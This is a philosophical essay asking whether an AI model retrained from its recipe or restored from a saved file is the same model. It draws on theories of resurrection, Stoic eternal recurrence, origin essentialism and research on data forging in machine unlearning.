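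Zimmerman doesn't believe that people survive in this way. He is a dualist, who thinks each person has an immaterial soul, and he offers the model on the materialist's behalf as a "just so" story. A dualist can use it only to say that the soul will rejoin the very body that died, but Hasker quotes Zimmerman as having "no confidence whatsoever" that anything like it happens.

### A decree that needs no blueprint

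Some philosophers hold that a particle's basic powers belong to its nature. If so, not even God could give it a new basic power, so Zimmerman has a fallback. He compares God to Frederick the Great, who might order his messengers, without naming anyone, to bring him the tallest man in the kingdom. If Jones is the tallest, the messengers bring Jones, but the same order would have led them to bring Robinson if he had been an inch taller than Jones.

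In the same way, God might command that there be a body just like the one Zimmerman had at his death. The command doesn't describe that body, so the new body's details depend on what the old one was like at death. Zimmerman concedes that this dependence may not be ordinary causation and calls it "quasi-causal", but he thinks it is direct enough.

One objection is that an all-knowing God remembers exactly how the old body was, and this memory, together with the command, seems to settle every detail of the new body during the gap. Zimmerman answers in a note that God has these beliefs because of how the body was, and that we can suppose they play no part in producing the new body. The No stand-in condition must therefore apply only to what would actually bring the new body about, not to facts from which someone could merely work out what it will be like.

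A developer can't issue a decree of this sort. An order for a model with whatever weight the old one had at its deletion is perfectly clear, but a computer can carry it out only by consulting a record. Frederick's messengers could measure Jones because Jones was still there. A developer who has kept only the recipe can order whatever weight the recipe yields, which is a different order, because it ignores any later change to the old weight. (Checking the result against a stored fingerprint of the old weights would give the original some influence, but only over whether the developer accepts the result.)

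### Has the right body survived?

Hasker argues that the falling-elevator model fails even if such jumps are possible. One of his objections builds on Hershenov's point about matter. A living body takes in new material gradually, but the body in the next world consists entirely of new material from its first moment. Zimmerman had replied that in quantum physics individual particles may not persist from one moment to the next, so it would be rash to require that a body keep some of its particles. Hasker suggests speaking instead of parcels of mass and energy, which can persist through changes of form. On Zimmerman's model, all of these parcels stay behind with the corpse.

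If the same rule applied to AI models, a model could not survive being copied to another machine, let alone retrained. Copying moves no matter, so a developer who transferred a model between servers and erased the first copy would have destroyed the model. People who work with models don't talk that way. Either the rule applies only to organisms, or these people usually use "the model" to mean something other than a particular piece of matter.

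Hasker also thinks Zimmerman has brought back the deception he wanted to avoid. If the body takes its organs along, as it surely must to be the same body, then the brain in the corpse was never part of a living person, although its matter was. Likewise, a kidney transplanted from the corpse would never have worked as a kidney before.

Hasker's remaining objection is about timing. He calls the dying man Alphonse, the body left on earth Boris and the body in the next world Carlos. As soon as Boris exists, Hasker says, there is a fact about whether Boris is Alphonse's body. But if Carlos is to appear later, it is not yet settled whether he will, since an explosion in the wrong spot could still prevent it. Hasker argues that a settled fact can't depend on an unsettled one, so Carlos's arrival can't stop Boris from being Alphonse's body, and Alphonse is dead. The argument assumes that only the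 present exists, which Zimmerman accepts. Zimmerman still seems to have a reply, because on van Inwagen's metaphysics a corpse is only a heap of particles, so Boris was never a candidate for being Alphonse.

A deleted model leaves no corpse, so nothing corresponds to Boris after the deletion. But suppose a developer reruns the recipe on Monday and deletes the original on Friday. From Monday to Friday two models exist, and the one on the old machine is surely the original. It would be very strange if the retrained model became the original on Friday because of something that happened on another computer. This is a problem for the more cautious claim that retraining brings a model back as long as no other copy exists.

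O'Connor and Jacobs (2010), in *Emergent Individuals and the Resurrection*, had already proposed a version of the model in which a person's survival doesn't depend on whether she has rivals. They differ from Zimmerman, first, in holding that all matter has always had a hidden tendency to split in this way, which appears only when a person is about to die, so God doesn't add a new power to the particles of a dying body. Second, they hold that each person has a "particularity", a basic ingredient that makes her this individual and not another exactly like her. If a person split into two living people, she would be whichever one had her particularity, or neither, even if nobody could tell. On this view, causal links are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

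Hasker accepts that this avoids the closest-continuer theory for anyone who believes in particularities. He then asks why a dying person's particularity should go to the next world rather than stay with the corpse. Saying that God decides would come too close to making identity a matter of divine command. The alternative is that every particle in the universe has a built-in bias towards the next world, which he finds hard to take seriously.

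O'Connor and Jacobs also object to settling identity by decree. They criticise Lynne Rudder Baker's view that a person goes wherever God decrees that their first-person perspective will go. They ask what would stop God from decreeing that a body with none of Augustine's psychology was Augustine. The same objection applies to a developer who simply declares that a retrained model is the old one.

O'Connor and Jacobs's own solution probably doesn't apply to models. They grant a particularity only to things with features beyond the features and arrangement of their parts, which they think conscious organisms have. As far as anyone knows, what a model does follows entirely from its weights, its code and the hardware. Someone who thought models were conscious in the way they think people are might disagree. Even then, causal links would have to carry the particularity from the original model to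 the retrained one, and retraining provides none.

### Survival that depends on a rival

In *Got to Have Soul*, Baltimore (2006) also mainly objects to making identity depend on whether a rival exists. He criticises Corcoran's 2001 account, in which a dying body, which Baltimore calls Etta, splits without any gap in existence and leaves one living successor and one corpse. For Corcoran, the living successor is Etta because the right causal relation links them. But God could have given the other successor the same relation to Etta, so that it lived too. Two bodies can't both be Etta, and neither has a better claim, so neither would be Etta. Baltimore concludes that on this account the living successor is Etta but might not have been. This conflicts with a widely accepted principle that if *x* is *y*, then *x* could not have failed to be *y*.

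Corcoran first replied by suggesting that a good God who exists necessarily would never let both successors live, since that would end the existence of one of his creatures. Baltimore answers that this doesn't explain why a second living body would end Etta's existence when it never touches her or the first body. Corcoran also suggested that something in the nature of immanent causation prevents it from leading to both successors, but he admitted that he couldn't say what.

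Stephen Davis proposed adding a rule that a survivor must be unique. He pointed out that some facts about a person depend on other people. For example, Barbara is a widow only if her husband is dead, and he can die without affecting her causally. Davis thought survival might be like that. Baltimore replies that such facts give us no reason to think survival is one of them, and that the rule seems to serve only to rescue the theory.

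The charge about necessity is the weaker half of Baltimore's case. Hasker explains that Zimmerman can say that if both successors had lived, the body in the next world would have been a different individual, one that in fact never exists. Identity would then not be accidental. Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, agrees that closest-continuer theories can respect the necessity of identity, but finds it implausible that a person's survival should depend on a rival who has no effect on that person. She accepts this kind of dependence for ships and houses, because convention, sentiment or business interests may decide whether a rebuilt ship is the old one.

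Baber's distinction matters for models because developers routinely copy them. If a developer loads one saved file onto a thousand servers, a strict closest-continuer theory implies that none of the thousand copies is the original, although a single restored copy would have been. That sounds wrong to me as an account of anything important, but it might work as a bookkeeping convention. It doesn't help the recipe principle, which makes no exception for rival candidates.

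### Restoring and retraining

The table applies Zimmerman's two conditions to models. It assumes that the developer saves the file at the very end of the original's existence and that only what each method needs survives the deletion.

| Method | Contribution: does the last stage help to cause the new one? | No stand-in: is there nothing in the gap that suffices by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling elevator | Yes | Yes |
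| Transporter | Yes | No: the stored pattern and the machine suffice |
| Restoring | Yes | No: the file and a working computer suffice |
| Retraining | No | No: the recipe and a working computer suffice |

Retraining meets neither condition. No stage of the original helps cause the retrained weights, and while the original is gone, the recipe and a computer running it are enough to produce them. In the one-weight rerun, for example, the new machine holds 2.25 after two steps, and the last step will turn that into 2.625 whatever the original was like.

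Whether restoring a deleted model satisfies Contribution depends on when the developer saved the file. If the developer saved it on Monday and deleted the model on Friday, the restored weights depend on the model's state on Monday, and Friday's stage contributed nothing. Taken literally, Contribution then fails even if the weights never changed during the week. Corcoran's looser requirement, that some stage before the gap be causally relevant to a stage after it, gives a more sensible result, because Monday's stage is enough. Retraining fails the looser requirement too.

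Restoring a model from a saved file meets the No stand-in condition only if the model never stopped existing. One could hold that the file is the model in an idle state, so deleting the working copy didn't destroy the model. Gasparov objects in *The Falling Elevator and Resurrection from the Dead* that Zimmerman's dying person escapes death and so is never resurrected, because the body that lives again was never dead. A model that survives as a file would have escaped deletion in much the same sense.

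A defender of retraining might argue that the model survives in its recipe. Engineers often store weights in compressed form, and a compressed file looks nothing like the weights until a program unpacks it. The recipe could be seen as a file that takes months to unpack. But a compressed file gets its contents from the weights, whereas the recipe was complete, or could have been, before the weights existed. If the recipe's existence were enough for the model to exist, the model would have existed before anyone trained it.

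Suppose instead that a file is only a record and that the model stops existing. Then restoring it fails the No stand-in condition, but there are good reasons to think the condition is too strict. It would also exclude Merricks's watch, because the parts on the bench and a competent watchmaker are enough to produce the reassembled watch. More generally, if the state of the world at one moment fixes what happens next, then at every moment in a gap there are conditions sufficient for whatever appears at the end of it. The condition would therefore exclude any return that didn't involve a miracle or very unusual physics.

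Zimmerman's reason for the condition comes from van Inwagen's idea that an organism must maintain itself, so an outside process can't do this for it. That reason also has little to do with models, because a model doesn't maintain itself even while it is running. External circuits refresh the memory that holds its weights. It seems reasonable to keep the condition for organisms, if van Inwagen is right about them, and to drop it for models.

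One objection is that the burned manuscript wasn't alive either, yet a perfect copy printed from a scan still wouldn't be the page Augustine wrote on. I think that is right about manuscripts, because we value them for being the very sheets someone touched. Few people care which chips held a model's weights. But anyone who thinks of a model as a particular physical object, like a manuscript, has a reason to keep the condition, and should then regard a restored model as a replica too.

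Dropping the condition allows a restored model to be the original, but not a retrained one, which still fails Contribution. To allow retraining as well, one would have to give up the demand for any causal link from the original. Merricks comes close to this view. He argues that there are no informative necessary and sufficient conditions for being the same person over time, and that a person could therefore return after a gap even if nothing explained why it was her. He imagines two exactly similar people who come into existence ten thousand years from now, one of whom is Napoleon. If that is possible, a retrained model might also be the original, with no further explanation. But then two models from the same recipe could differ in the same way, with only one of them being the original, and the recipe principle would be false.

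## The view that the same origin is enough

People who think that rerunning an old recipe would bring a model back usually reason that the recipe made the old model what it was, so whatever the recipe makes next is that model again. On this view, the recipe explains why the retrained model is the original, whereas it would be irrelevant if the two could be the same for no reason at all. The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought about the whole universe in much the same way.

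In *The Stoic Cosmos*, Salles explains that the Stoics believed the present order of the world repeats an identical earlier one, and that it has perished and returned infinitely many times. Salles, Araiza and Molina (2002) reconstruct the reasoning in *Ortodoxia y heterodoxia en la idea estoica del eterno retorno*. The sun's heat keeps living things alive, but it also slowly dries the world out until everything burns. The fire goes out when it has no fuel left, and a new world forms. Since the old world was the best possible one, any change would be for the worse, so the new world has to be exactly like it.

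The Stoics also believed in something like a recorded recipe. Matan Schapiro, in Scripta Classica Israelica (2026), quotes an ancient report that the original fire resembles a seed and holds the causes of all past, present and future events. Nemesius, a fourth-century Christian bishop, reports the Stoic view that the same causes must always have the same results. The Stoics concluded that Socrates and Plato will exist again, with the same friends and fellow citizens, and that every city, village and field will return.

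### Will it be Socrates?

The Stoics disagreed about whether the man who returns is Socrates. Zeno, who founded the school, thought he is. Others, probably including Zeno's successor Cleanthes, thought he is only a perfect replica. In *Against Celsus*, the Christian critic Origen describes their version, in which someone exactly like Socrates will marry a woman exactly like Xanthippe, and men exactly like Anytus and Meletus will accuse him. Origen couldn't see how the world could be the same world if the things in it were only exactly alike.

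Salles and colleagues suggest a motive for the replica view. Cleanthes taught that souls outlive their bodies, but only until the great fire. If a man's soul makes him who he is and the fire destroys that soul, it is hard to see how he could be the one who comes back.

A later group held that the same individuals return with slight differences. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, gives their example of a man who loses his freckles. He doesn't become someone else, so a man with freckles in this world could be the same man as one without them in the next.

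*The Stoic cosmos* (2025), a review of Salles's book in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, sorts these theories by whether the events are exactly alike and whether the individuals are numerically the same. The last column adds each theory's counterpart for retraining.

| Stoic view | Events exactly alike? | Same individuals? | Parallel claim about retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno and Chrysippus | Yes | Yes | Equal weights, same model |
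| The replica view | Yes | No | Equal weights, different model |
| The freckles view | No | Yes | Slightly different weights, same model |

A defender of the recipe principle who counts ordinary, inexact reruns as following the same recipe needs something like the freckles view.

### Chrysippus's argument

Chrysippus, who led the school after Cleanthes, defended Zeno's answer. He thought every individual has a peculiar quality, one that nothing else has. According to Eric Lewis's *The Stoics on Identity and Individuation* (1995), the Stoics held that an individual exists if and only if some matter has its peculiar quality. For example, Socrates is whatever has the peculiar quality of Socrates.

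This theory arose partly from a dispute about knowledge. The Stoics thought that a perfectly wise person would never mistake one thing for another. Their sceptical opponents asked what such a person would do if shown two identical eggs in turn. The Stoics replied that no two things are ever exactly alike, so a good enough observer could always find a difference.

Salles and colleagues reconstruct the argument about recurrence as follows:

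1. Each individual has a quality that fixes which individual it is.
2. All the qualities in this world return in the next one.
3. So the quality that makes someone Socrates returns, and Socrates returns with it.

This argument works well against the replica view, whose supporters already accepted the second step. Salles and colleagues think Chrysippus also had a moral reason to reject that view, although no ancient text records this. If the next Anytus were a different man, he would have to accuse Socrates because a stranger had done so in an earlier world, so he would be hard to blame.

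In Chrysippus's argument, the shared cause only explains why the same qualities return. The qualities themselves are enough to make someone Socrates, so by the same reasoning Socrates would also exist in a world that came out exactly like ours by luck. As with Hick's replicas, identity depends on the match with the original rather than on how the copy was made.

Alexander raised a puzzle that is closer to the recipe principle itself. He asked why numerically the same things shouldn't come back if the same matter always remains and the cause that shapes it is always the same. John Philoponus, who discussed the puzzle in the sixth century, answers that even if Socrates were born again, he would not be the same man, because a single thing can't have intervals in which it doesn't exist. Something stays one thing over time only if it exists continuously, so coming from the same ingredients isn't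 enough.

Merricks's watch example suggests that the ban on intervals is too strict, but the other half of the answer doesn't depend on that ban. The same ingredients and the same maker would explain why a second Socrates was like the first, but they wouldn't settle whether he *was* the first.

### Different dates and surroundings

In the strict Stoic theory, everything returns together, perhaps including the date. Simplicius, another sixth-century commentator, thought it was reasonable to ask whether the person who exists now and the one in the next world are numerically the same, or whether the rearrangement of the world makes them different. Schapiro takes the Stoics to have thought that time is only a measure of the world's motion. If so, two exactly similar cycles don't happen at different times, and it is unclear why there are two cycles and not one. Schapiro's solution is that God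 recognises the end of each cycle, and these acts put the cycles in order. Salles thinks the Stoics could treat differences between times as basic, so that two battles of Austerlitz could be exactly alike and still happen at different times.

Retraining doesn't raise this problem, because the two runs happen on different dates. But that makes Chrysippus's argument harder to apply, since the developer repeats only a small part of history and the rest of the world has changed. The new model runs on a different chip, in a different year, and answers different people. If those facts are among a model's qualities, then the new model lacks some of the original's qualities.

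A defender can reply that they are external facts, like the freckles. This is reasonable, since nobody thinks a model becomes a different model when the date changes or when an engineer moves it to another server. If a model's peculiar quality is its exact set of weights, a rerun that produces the same bits restores that quality, and Chrysippus would conclude that it restores the model too.

A set of weights is a poor candidate for a peculiar quality. The Stoics thought that one individual could not occupy two separate lumps of matter at once, and therefore that no two lumps could have the same peculiar quality at once. Yet machines often hold bitwise-identical weights at the same time, as in Speck and Shepard's experiment. Either one individual was in several places, which the Stoics ruled out, or the weights don't determine which individual a model is. If they don't, the return of the weights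 doesn't prove that the same individual has returned.

Eric Lewis adds that the Stoics didn't think ships and other composite artefacts had peculiar qualities, so they might not have applied the argument to a model. Their theory also includes a physical connection that retraining lacks. The old world turned into the fire from which the new world grew, but a deleted model doesn't turn into its recipe.

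### Same matter, same plan

The American philosopher Saul Kripke drew a different connection between origin and identity in lectures given in 1970. He argued that a thing's origin is essential to it. The wooden table in his lecture room could not have come from a completely different block of wood, and Queen Elizabeth II could not have come from a totally different sperm and egg. Someone with other parents might have had her name and job, but would not have been her.

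Kripke's claim makes a certain origin necessary for being a particular thing, but not sufficient. If he is right, the Queen could not have had entirely different parents. But Princess Margaret had the same parents and was a different person. Applied to models, the claim would mean that the deleted model could not have come from a completely different recipe, but not that every model made from the old recipe is the deleted one.

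Even the claim that the same origin is necessary is controversial. Robertson (1998), in *Possibilities and the Arguments for Origin Essentialism*, writes that she doesn't share the intuition behind it, and *Necessity of Origins and Multi-Origin Art* uses a theory about works of art to argue that it is false.

The principle that a defender of retraining needs appears in the arguments for Kripke's claim. Graeme Forbes developed such arguments mainly for living things, and Nathan Salmon for artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism* explains Nathan Salmon's version with a table, *a*, that a carpenter made from some matter, *m*. The carpenter could have made *a* from *m* and also made a second table, *b*, from matter that has nothing in common with *m*. Now assume the principle that any table made from that other matter would have to be *b*. Then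 *a* could never have been made from it, because *a* would have had to be *b*, and *a* and *b* are different tables.

The argument depends on the supposition that the other matter could only ever have become *b*. Salmon considered three versions of this sufficiency principle.

1. *The same matter makes the same table.* This is too strong, because the carpenter could have used the matter of a pedestal table to make a folding table, which would have been a different table.
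2. *The same matter and the same plan make the same table.* This is very nearly the recipe principle for furniture. But suppose the owner repairs a table over the years until none of its original matter is left, and then someone gathers the old matter and builds another table to the same plan. There are now two tables in the room, and the principle implies that they are one.
3. *The same matter and the same plan make the same table, provided that nobody makes any other table from that matter to that plan.* Salmon adopted this version.

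Salmon considered the closest thing to a recipe principle for tables and rejected it. The version he kept compares possible worlds, which are complete ways history could have gone. It doesn't say that two tables made at different times are one table. Suppose the carpenter built the table on a Monday but could have waited until Tuesday and used the same wood and plan. It is natural to think he would have made this very table a day later.

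The same is true of models. If a developer who trained a model on Monday had run the same recipe on Tuesday instead, it seems right that the same model would have existed, only later. This may be why the recipe principle seems attractive. But that example involves one run that could have happened at another time, while retraining involves two runs that both happen. Someone can accept that the recipe settles which model the developer would have produced on Tuesday without accepting that a second run produces the first model again.

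### Using the same origin twice

Salmon's third version still faces what philosophers call the recycling problem. Call the repaired table *c*, and the later table, built from its discarded matter, *d*. The world could have ended before anyone built *d*, leaving *c* as the only table ever made from that matter to that plan. Or the carpenter could have given up before making *c*, and someone could have used the matter years later to make *d*, which would then have been the only one. The principle therefore implies that *c* and *d* are the same table, even though they stand side by side.

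Salmon replied that *d* could not have existed without *c*. Forbes answered a similar problem in a similar way, saying that the order is essential, so *c* has to be the first table made from that matter to that plan and *d* has to be the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this has less intuitive support than Kripke's original claim, so an argument that needs it may not add much to the intuition itself.

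This reply undermines the claim that retraining produces the same model. If order is essential, then the original model is essentially the first product of its recipe and the retrained model is essentially the second. No model can be both, so the principle, as philosophers have repaired it, implies that the retrained model is not the original.

Data also make recycling much easier than wood does. A piece of wood can be in only one table at a time, so someone must take it out of the first table before using it to make a second. The first table survives this only if its owner replaces every part. That rarely happens, so a rule about the only table made from some wood covers nearly every real table. Training, by contrast, doesn't use up the data. The number 3 is still available after the one-weight run, and a thousand machines could read it at once. Whether a model is the only one from its recipe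 therefore depends on whether anyone ever runs the recipe again.

Training data also don't become part of a model the way wood becomes part of a table. The number 3 isn't a part of the weight 2.625. Physically, the weight consists of charges in a chip, and those charges were never part of the recipe. If "the same matter" means the same chip, retraining on another machine doesn't meet even the condition that Salmon found too weak.

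A defender might prefer an example that Robertson takes from David Kaplan. A museum hires a philosopher to take Columbus's ship the *Niña* apart in his garage and reassemble it in the museum. He replaces each plank before he removes the next, so a complete ship stays in the garage. Most people would still say that the ship in the museum is the *Niña*. Here the same material and plan seem to count for more than a continuous history. But the planks in the museum came from the *Niña* and still have its worm holes and repairs, whereas training data are not parts removed from the old model.

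### Recipes that differ by one document

Kripke was careful to say "completely different" and "totally different". A table could surely have contained a few different nails. But if it could always have differed by one more nail or molecule, repeating that step leads to the conclusion that it could have come from completely different wood.

Salmon blocks this by denying that whatever is possibly possible is possible, which departs from the usual logic of possibility. If the table had contained some different molecules, it could have been a little more different still, but it doesn't follow that it could actually have been that different. Forbes treats the problem as one of vagueness, like the question of how many grains make a heap. Robertson argues that Salmon's sufficiency principle can't be right if slight variations in a table's origin are possible.

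The same problem affects training. It would be odd to say that a model trained on billions of web pages could not have existed if one blog had gone offline the day before. So perhaps a model retrained with one page missing should also count as the same model. Suppose a developer trains a series of models, replacing one document each time, until the last model shares no data with the first. If replacing one document never produces a different model, then the first and last are the same model, because identity is transitive.

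Salmon's solution doesn't help here, because it is about what could have happened, while the developer actually trained all these models. A defender of the recipe principle has to accept a vague boundary, choose an arbitrary one, or insist on exactly the same recipe. The last option is the clearest, though it excludes many reruns.

### Edwards and the moon

Neither the Stoics nor Salmon and Forbes explain how an outside cause could take the place of a thing's own earlier stages. The New England theologian Jonathan Edwards tried to explain this when he defended the doctrine that God alone keeps created things in existence. He was writing about original sin, and he needed a theory of how anything lasts to show how God could justly hold people guilty of what Adam did.

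Edwards argued that the moon's existence now can't be an effect of its existence a moment ago. He thought that a cause can't act when it doesn't exist, and that the past moment is over when the present one begins. So he concluded that God must create the moon anew at every moment. He compared the moon to an image in a mirror, which new rays of light produce at each instant. The earlier image does nothing to keep it in place, and it vanishes at once if someone blocks the light.

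On this theory, the moon's successive stages have a common cause, but none of them produces the next. The original and retrained models are related in the same way. If the moon still persists through its stages, then the fact that the old weights did nothing to produce the new ones does not show that the retrained model is a different model.

That is a serious argument, and atheists can't dismiss it just by denying that God exists. (IC) is meant to hold necessarily, so it is false if things could last in a world like the one Edwards described. Supporters of (IC) have to say either that such a world is impossible or that its moons would really be series of very short-lived moons.

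But Edwards didn't think that a shared cause was enough. On his view, God produces both the moon and every fish in the sea at this moment, so if having the same cause made things identical, the moon and the fish would be the same thing. Something else has to determine which effects belong together, and Edwards held that God does this by deciding to unite certain successive effects and treat them as one. On this account, an old tree is the same plant as the sprout it grew from because God has made them one, even though they may not have an atom in common. In the same way, God can count Adam and his descendants as one for the purpose of guilt.

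So the decree makes the stages into one thing, and a recipe includes no such decree. The example of Adam also adds to O'Connor and Jacobs's objection to settling identity by decree, because a decree that can unite a man with people born thousands of years after him can unite almost anything.

Someone could reply that a recipe is a much more specific cause than God. God makes everything, but the one-weight recipe produces only models with a particular training history, so it doesn't group unrelated things such as moons and fish. This removes the need for a decree to sort the effects into kinds, but it doesn't establish that two effects of the same specific cause are one thing rather than two things of the same kind.

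Edwards's God also differs from a developer with only a recipe in preserving later changes. If a meteorite made a crater on the moon yesterday, the moon God makes today has that crater. Even if yesterday's moon has no power to produce today's, God regularly bases each state of a thing on the one before. Retraining from a recipe discards every change made after the original run. God would resemble the developer if God restored the moon each morning to how it was when it first formed, and it is much less obvious that a moon like that would be a single lasting object.

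### The dataset as the model

Machine learning has a version of the idea that origin is what counts. In the blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), James Betker, who worked at OpenAI and had trained many image and text generators, argues that models trained on the same data for long enough, with enough weights, all converge to the same point. He reports that large networks with quite different architectures produce the same images. He concludes that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and that names such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to datasets, not to weights.

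If that is right, deleting the weights is a minor loss, because the thing the name refers to exists as long as the data do, and retraining only makes it usable again. This view counts even more models as the same than the recipe principle does. Two companies that trained different networks on the same data would have the same model, whatever seeds or settings they used.

Betker's 2023 post is best read as a practitioner's observation, mostly about behaviour, and it gives no measurements. Speck and Shepard's models had different weights when trained from different seeds, but that doesn't refute Betker's claim, which is about what large models do after long training. The claim also fits current models less well because developers now do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The complete dataset may therefore not exist before training begins.

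Betker's conclusion about names goes further than his evidence, because even perfect convergence would show only that the resulting models were alike. Two students who memorize the same textbook can give the same answer to every question in it and still be two students.

A related proposal is that the training process fixes a model's identity. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, points out that this still requires a rule for when two runs produce the same system. Under the recipe principle, two runs produce the same system if they follow the same recipe. But "the same process" could also mean the same particular run, which is how the AI safety essay on sameness defines pretrain identity. In that case, a retrained model is never the original. Someone who thinks a model is the product of its training needs a separate reason to prefer the recipe to the run.

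### Twins and casts

Identical twins come from the same fertilised egg, but they are two people. Robertson observes in a footnote that this plainly refutes the idea that having the same origin is sufficient for being the same organism, and that writers on the subject tend to forget it. Harold Noonan called a principle of this kind the common-sense view and criticised it at length without mentioning twins. Robertson says that a principle Forbes endorsed commits him to the view that the twins are different sorts of thing.

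A defender of the recipe principle can fairly object that twins don't share a complete recipe. They grow in different positions in the womb, and small accidents affect their cells differently from the start. An exact recipe for a model, by contrast, includes everything that affects the weights. So twins show that the same ingredients aren't enough, but perhaps not that the same ingredients and process together would fall short.

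Casting avoids most of that difficulty. Suppose a sculptor pours two bronze statues from one mould, using the same alloy at the same temperature, and they come out exactly alike. They are still two statues, because the sculptor can sell one or melt it down and keep the other. Making the process more exact wouldn't change that. The statues are made of different bronze, but models on different chips are also made of different matter.

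If a developer runs the one-weight recipe on two machines at once, both runs end with a weight of 2.625, and the recipe principle implies that they produce one model. If the developer then fine-tunes the weight on the first machine to 2.6, that one model has a weight of both 2.6 and 2.625 at the same time, which is impossible. So the recipe principle is false for particular models.

The same origin might still be enough for models that exist one after another. In the most favourable version of the mould case, the sculptor casts a statue on Monday, melts it down on Tuesday, and pours the same bronze into the same mould on Wednesday. The matter, the plan and the maker are all the same, and the two statues never exist at the same time. Any initials scratched into Monday's statue would be missing from Wednesday's, though some people may still feel that Monday's statue is back. Nothing that happened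 to the first statue would explain the shape of the second. The mould explains both shapes, as it would if the sculptor had used new bronze and left the first statue standing.

In an ordinary sense, the sculptor has made the same work again, because people call every cast in an edition the same work. But foundries also number the casts, and melting down the first cast doesn't turn the next one into it.

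## Views on which the cause of the weights does not settle identity

Someone who only wants to see a bronze sculpture can look at any cast in the edition, although a buyer cares which cast it is. People often talk about AI models the way the viewer thinks about casts. When they say that two phones use the same model, they don't care which chips hold its weights or how the weights got there.

Two models could count as the same model because they have the same weight values, do the same job, or satisfy a rule that people have adopted. On any of these accounts, a retrained model could in principle be the original without a causal chain from the old weights to the new ones. But on most of them, identity doesn't depend on the training recipe either.

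### The model as a pattern

If "the model" means an architecture plus a string of numbers, a retrained model is the same model if and only if its numbers match the original's bit for bit.

But a user who misses an old chatbot may be missing something else. Besides the abstract model, the hardware instance and the virtual instance, David Chalmers considers a fourth candidate for what we talk to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) describes it as a "thread", roughly the series of hardware instances that handle a conversation in turn. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours virtual entities bound to these threads and calls them "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

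Suppose a developer deletes a model's weights, reruns the recipe and gets the same bits. The abstract model is the same, but the hardware instance is not, because the old machine stopped running the model when the developer deleted the weights.

A thread is a harder case. A large service may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines. Each machine loads its weights from a shared file and gets only the text of the conversation from the machine before it. Suppose the developer kept the transcript and gives it to the retrained model. The new machine gets the text from the old ones and its weights from elsewhere, just as each of the old machines did. If a thread can ordinarily pass between machines, it is hard to see why it couldn't pass to this one. The same goes for a virtual instance, if it lasts as long as its conversation.

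The thread would survive because of the transcript, though, not the recipe. A model restored from a file would continue the conversation equally well.

Jonathan Birch argues that because several language models may take part in producing one conversation, no continuous mind corresponds to the character the user meets, who is only the user's projection. If Birch is right, retraining cannot bring back a user's old companion, because there was no such companion to begin with. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against his view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

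### Different data, same weights

If a model is just a pattern, two different recipes can produce the same model. Suppose the one-weight run used the numbers 2 and 4 instead of 3, and the program averaged their slopes at each step. The slope is 2(*w* − 2) for 2 and 2(*w* − 4) for 4, and their average is 2(*w* − 3), the same as the slope for 3. The weight therefore still goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, although 3 is no longer in the data.

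Large models also learn from averages over batches of examples. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked whether different batches could lead to the same weights in practice. They were interested in privacy. A person may have a legal right to make a company remove their data from a model, and the sure way to do that is to retrain without the data, which is expensive. A dishonest company could instead keep the old weights and edit the training log, replacing each batch that contains the person's data with another that produces almost the same update to the weights. The researchers call this forging.

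Forging is possible because averages over large samples tend to be similar. The probability that a batch's training step differs from the overall average by ε or more is at most σ²/(*b*ε²), where σ² measures how much the step varies from one example to another and *b* is the number of examples in the batch. If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. In a test on a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues drew many random batches without the unwanted example and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged step produced weights that differed from the originals by about a millionth.

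The pattern account requires the numbers to be exactly equal, so even a difference of a millionth matters. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of samples could have produced exactly the same training step. Every checkpoint in its experiments met these conditions, including some that the earlier method had counted as forgeable. Small errors also grew during training into clear differences between the final models.

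Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, point out that this analysis covers only the existing methods, which look for replacements inside the original dataset. They considered replacements from outside it. For fully connected networks that sort inputs into categories, they proved that no single example can replace another exactly, just as no number except 3 gives the slope 2(*w* − 3) by itself. A whole batch can have infinitely many exact replacements if it has enough values to adjust, but most of these may not be legitimate data. An image's pixel values must be between 0 and 255, for example, and nobody has an efficient way to find a replacement that respects such limits. Likewise, if only numbers of 3 or more counted as valid data in the one-weight run, the only pair that would work is two 3s.

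Even approximate replacements are rare. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved in *The Measure of Deception* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of the set of suitable examples shrinks at least as fast as ε raised to the power (*d* − *r*)/2. Here ε is the error a checker will tolerate, *d* is the number of values in an example, and *r* is roughly the number of directions in which the example can change with little effect on the training step. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 2, making ε ten times smaller makes this upper bound on the volume 10,000 times smaller.

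Training on other data is unlikely to reproduce a large model's weights. If the developer has no saved copy, rerunning the recipe may be the only practical way to get them back, but that doesn't make the recipe part of what the model is. On the pattern account, the 2.625 that came from 2 and 4 is the same model as the 2.625 that came from 3, while a rerun of the original recipe that produces 2.7 because of rounding is a different model.

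Thudi and colleagues, however, concluded that a definition of unlearning has to refer to the procedure used, because the same weights could have come from different data, and so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model has unlearned something. "Did this model learn from my letters?" is a sensible question, but the weights alone don't determine the answer. Someone who thinks models are patterns can reply that the question is about a training run and not about the model. But one could also conclude that a model is more than its weights.

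### Words and sonatas

Some philosophers think that words and musical works are types with histories. In "Words" (1990), David Kaplan rejects the idea that a word is a pattern of letters or sounds. He thinks that someone creates a word and that it then spreads as people hear it, remember it and repeat it. Each utterance is a stage of the word, and this transmission unites the stages, even when they are not alike. A speaker with a heavy cold can still repeat a name, however odd it sounds. Kaplan also counts his own first name and David Hume's as two names that happen to be spelled alike.

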